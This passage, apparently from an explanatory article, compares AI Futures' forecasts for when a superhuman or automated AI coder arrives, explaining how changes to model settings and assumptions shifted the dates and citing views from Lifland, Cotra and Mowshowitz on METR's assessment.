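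Removing the multiples seems to bring the forecast forward by about a year. With settings from another forecaster, Eli Lifland, the December 2025 model gives the end of 2031 for the superhuman coder and late 2030 for the automated coder. The comparison is rough because the first date comes from a single run with typical settings, while the second is the median of many runs with varied settings. The automated coder also doesn't have to match the best programmers, so the speed requirement accounts for only part of the gap.

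Changes to the model itself moved the dates much further. With its typical settings, the earlier model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027, almost five years earlier than the newer model did. AI Futures attributes about two years of the delay to AI having a smaller effect on research before that milestone in the newer model, which includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Adding a limit on computing for experiments accounts for about another year.

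These forecasts predate METR's assessment. Cotra thinks its findings, taken at face value, imply much earlier dates than most outside forecasters, including the AI 2027 team, had projected. Mowshowitz puts the acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of the original AI 2027 schedule, which the team had moved away from in its 2025 update.
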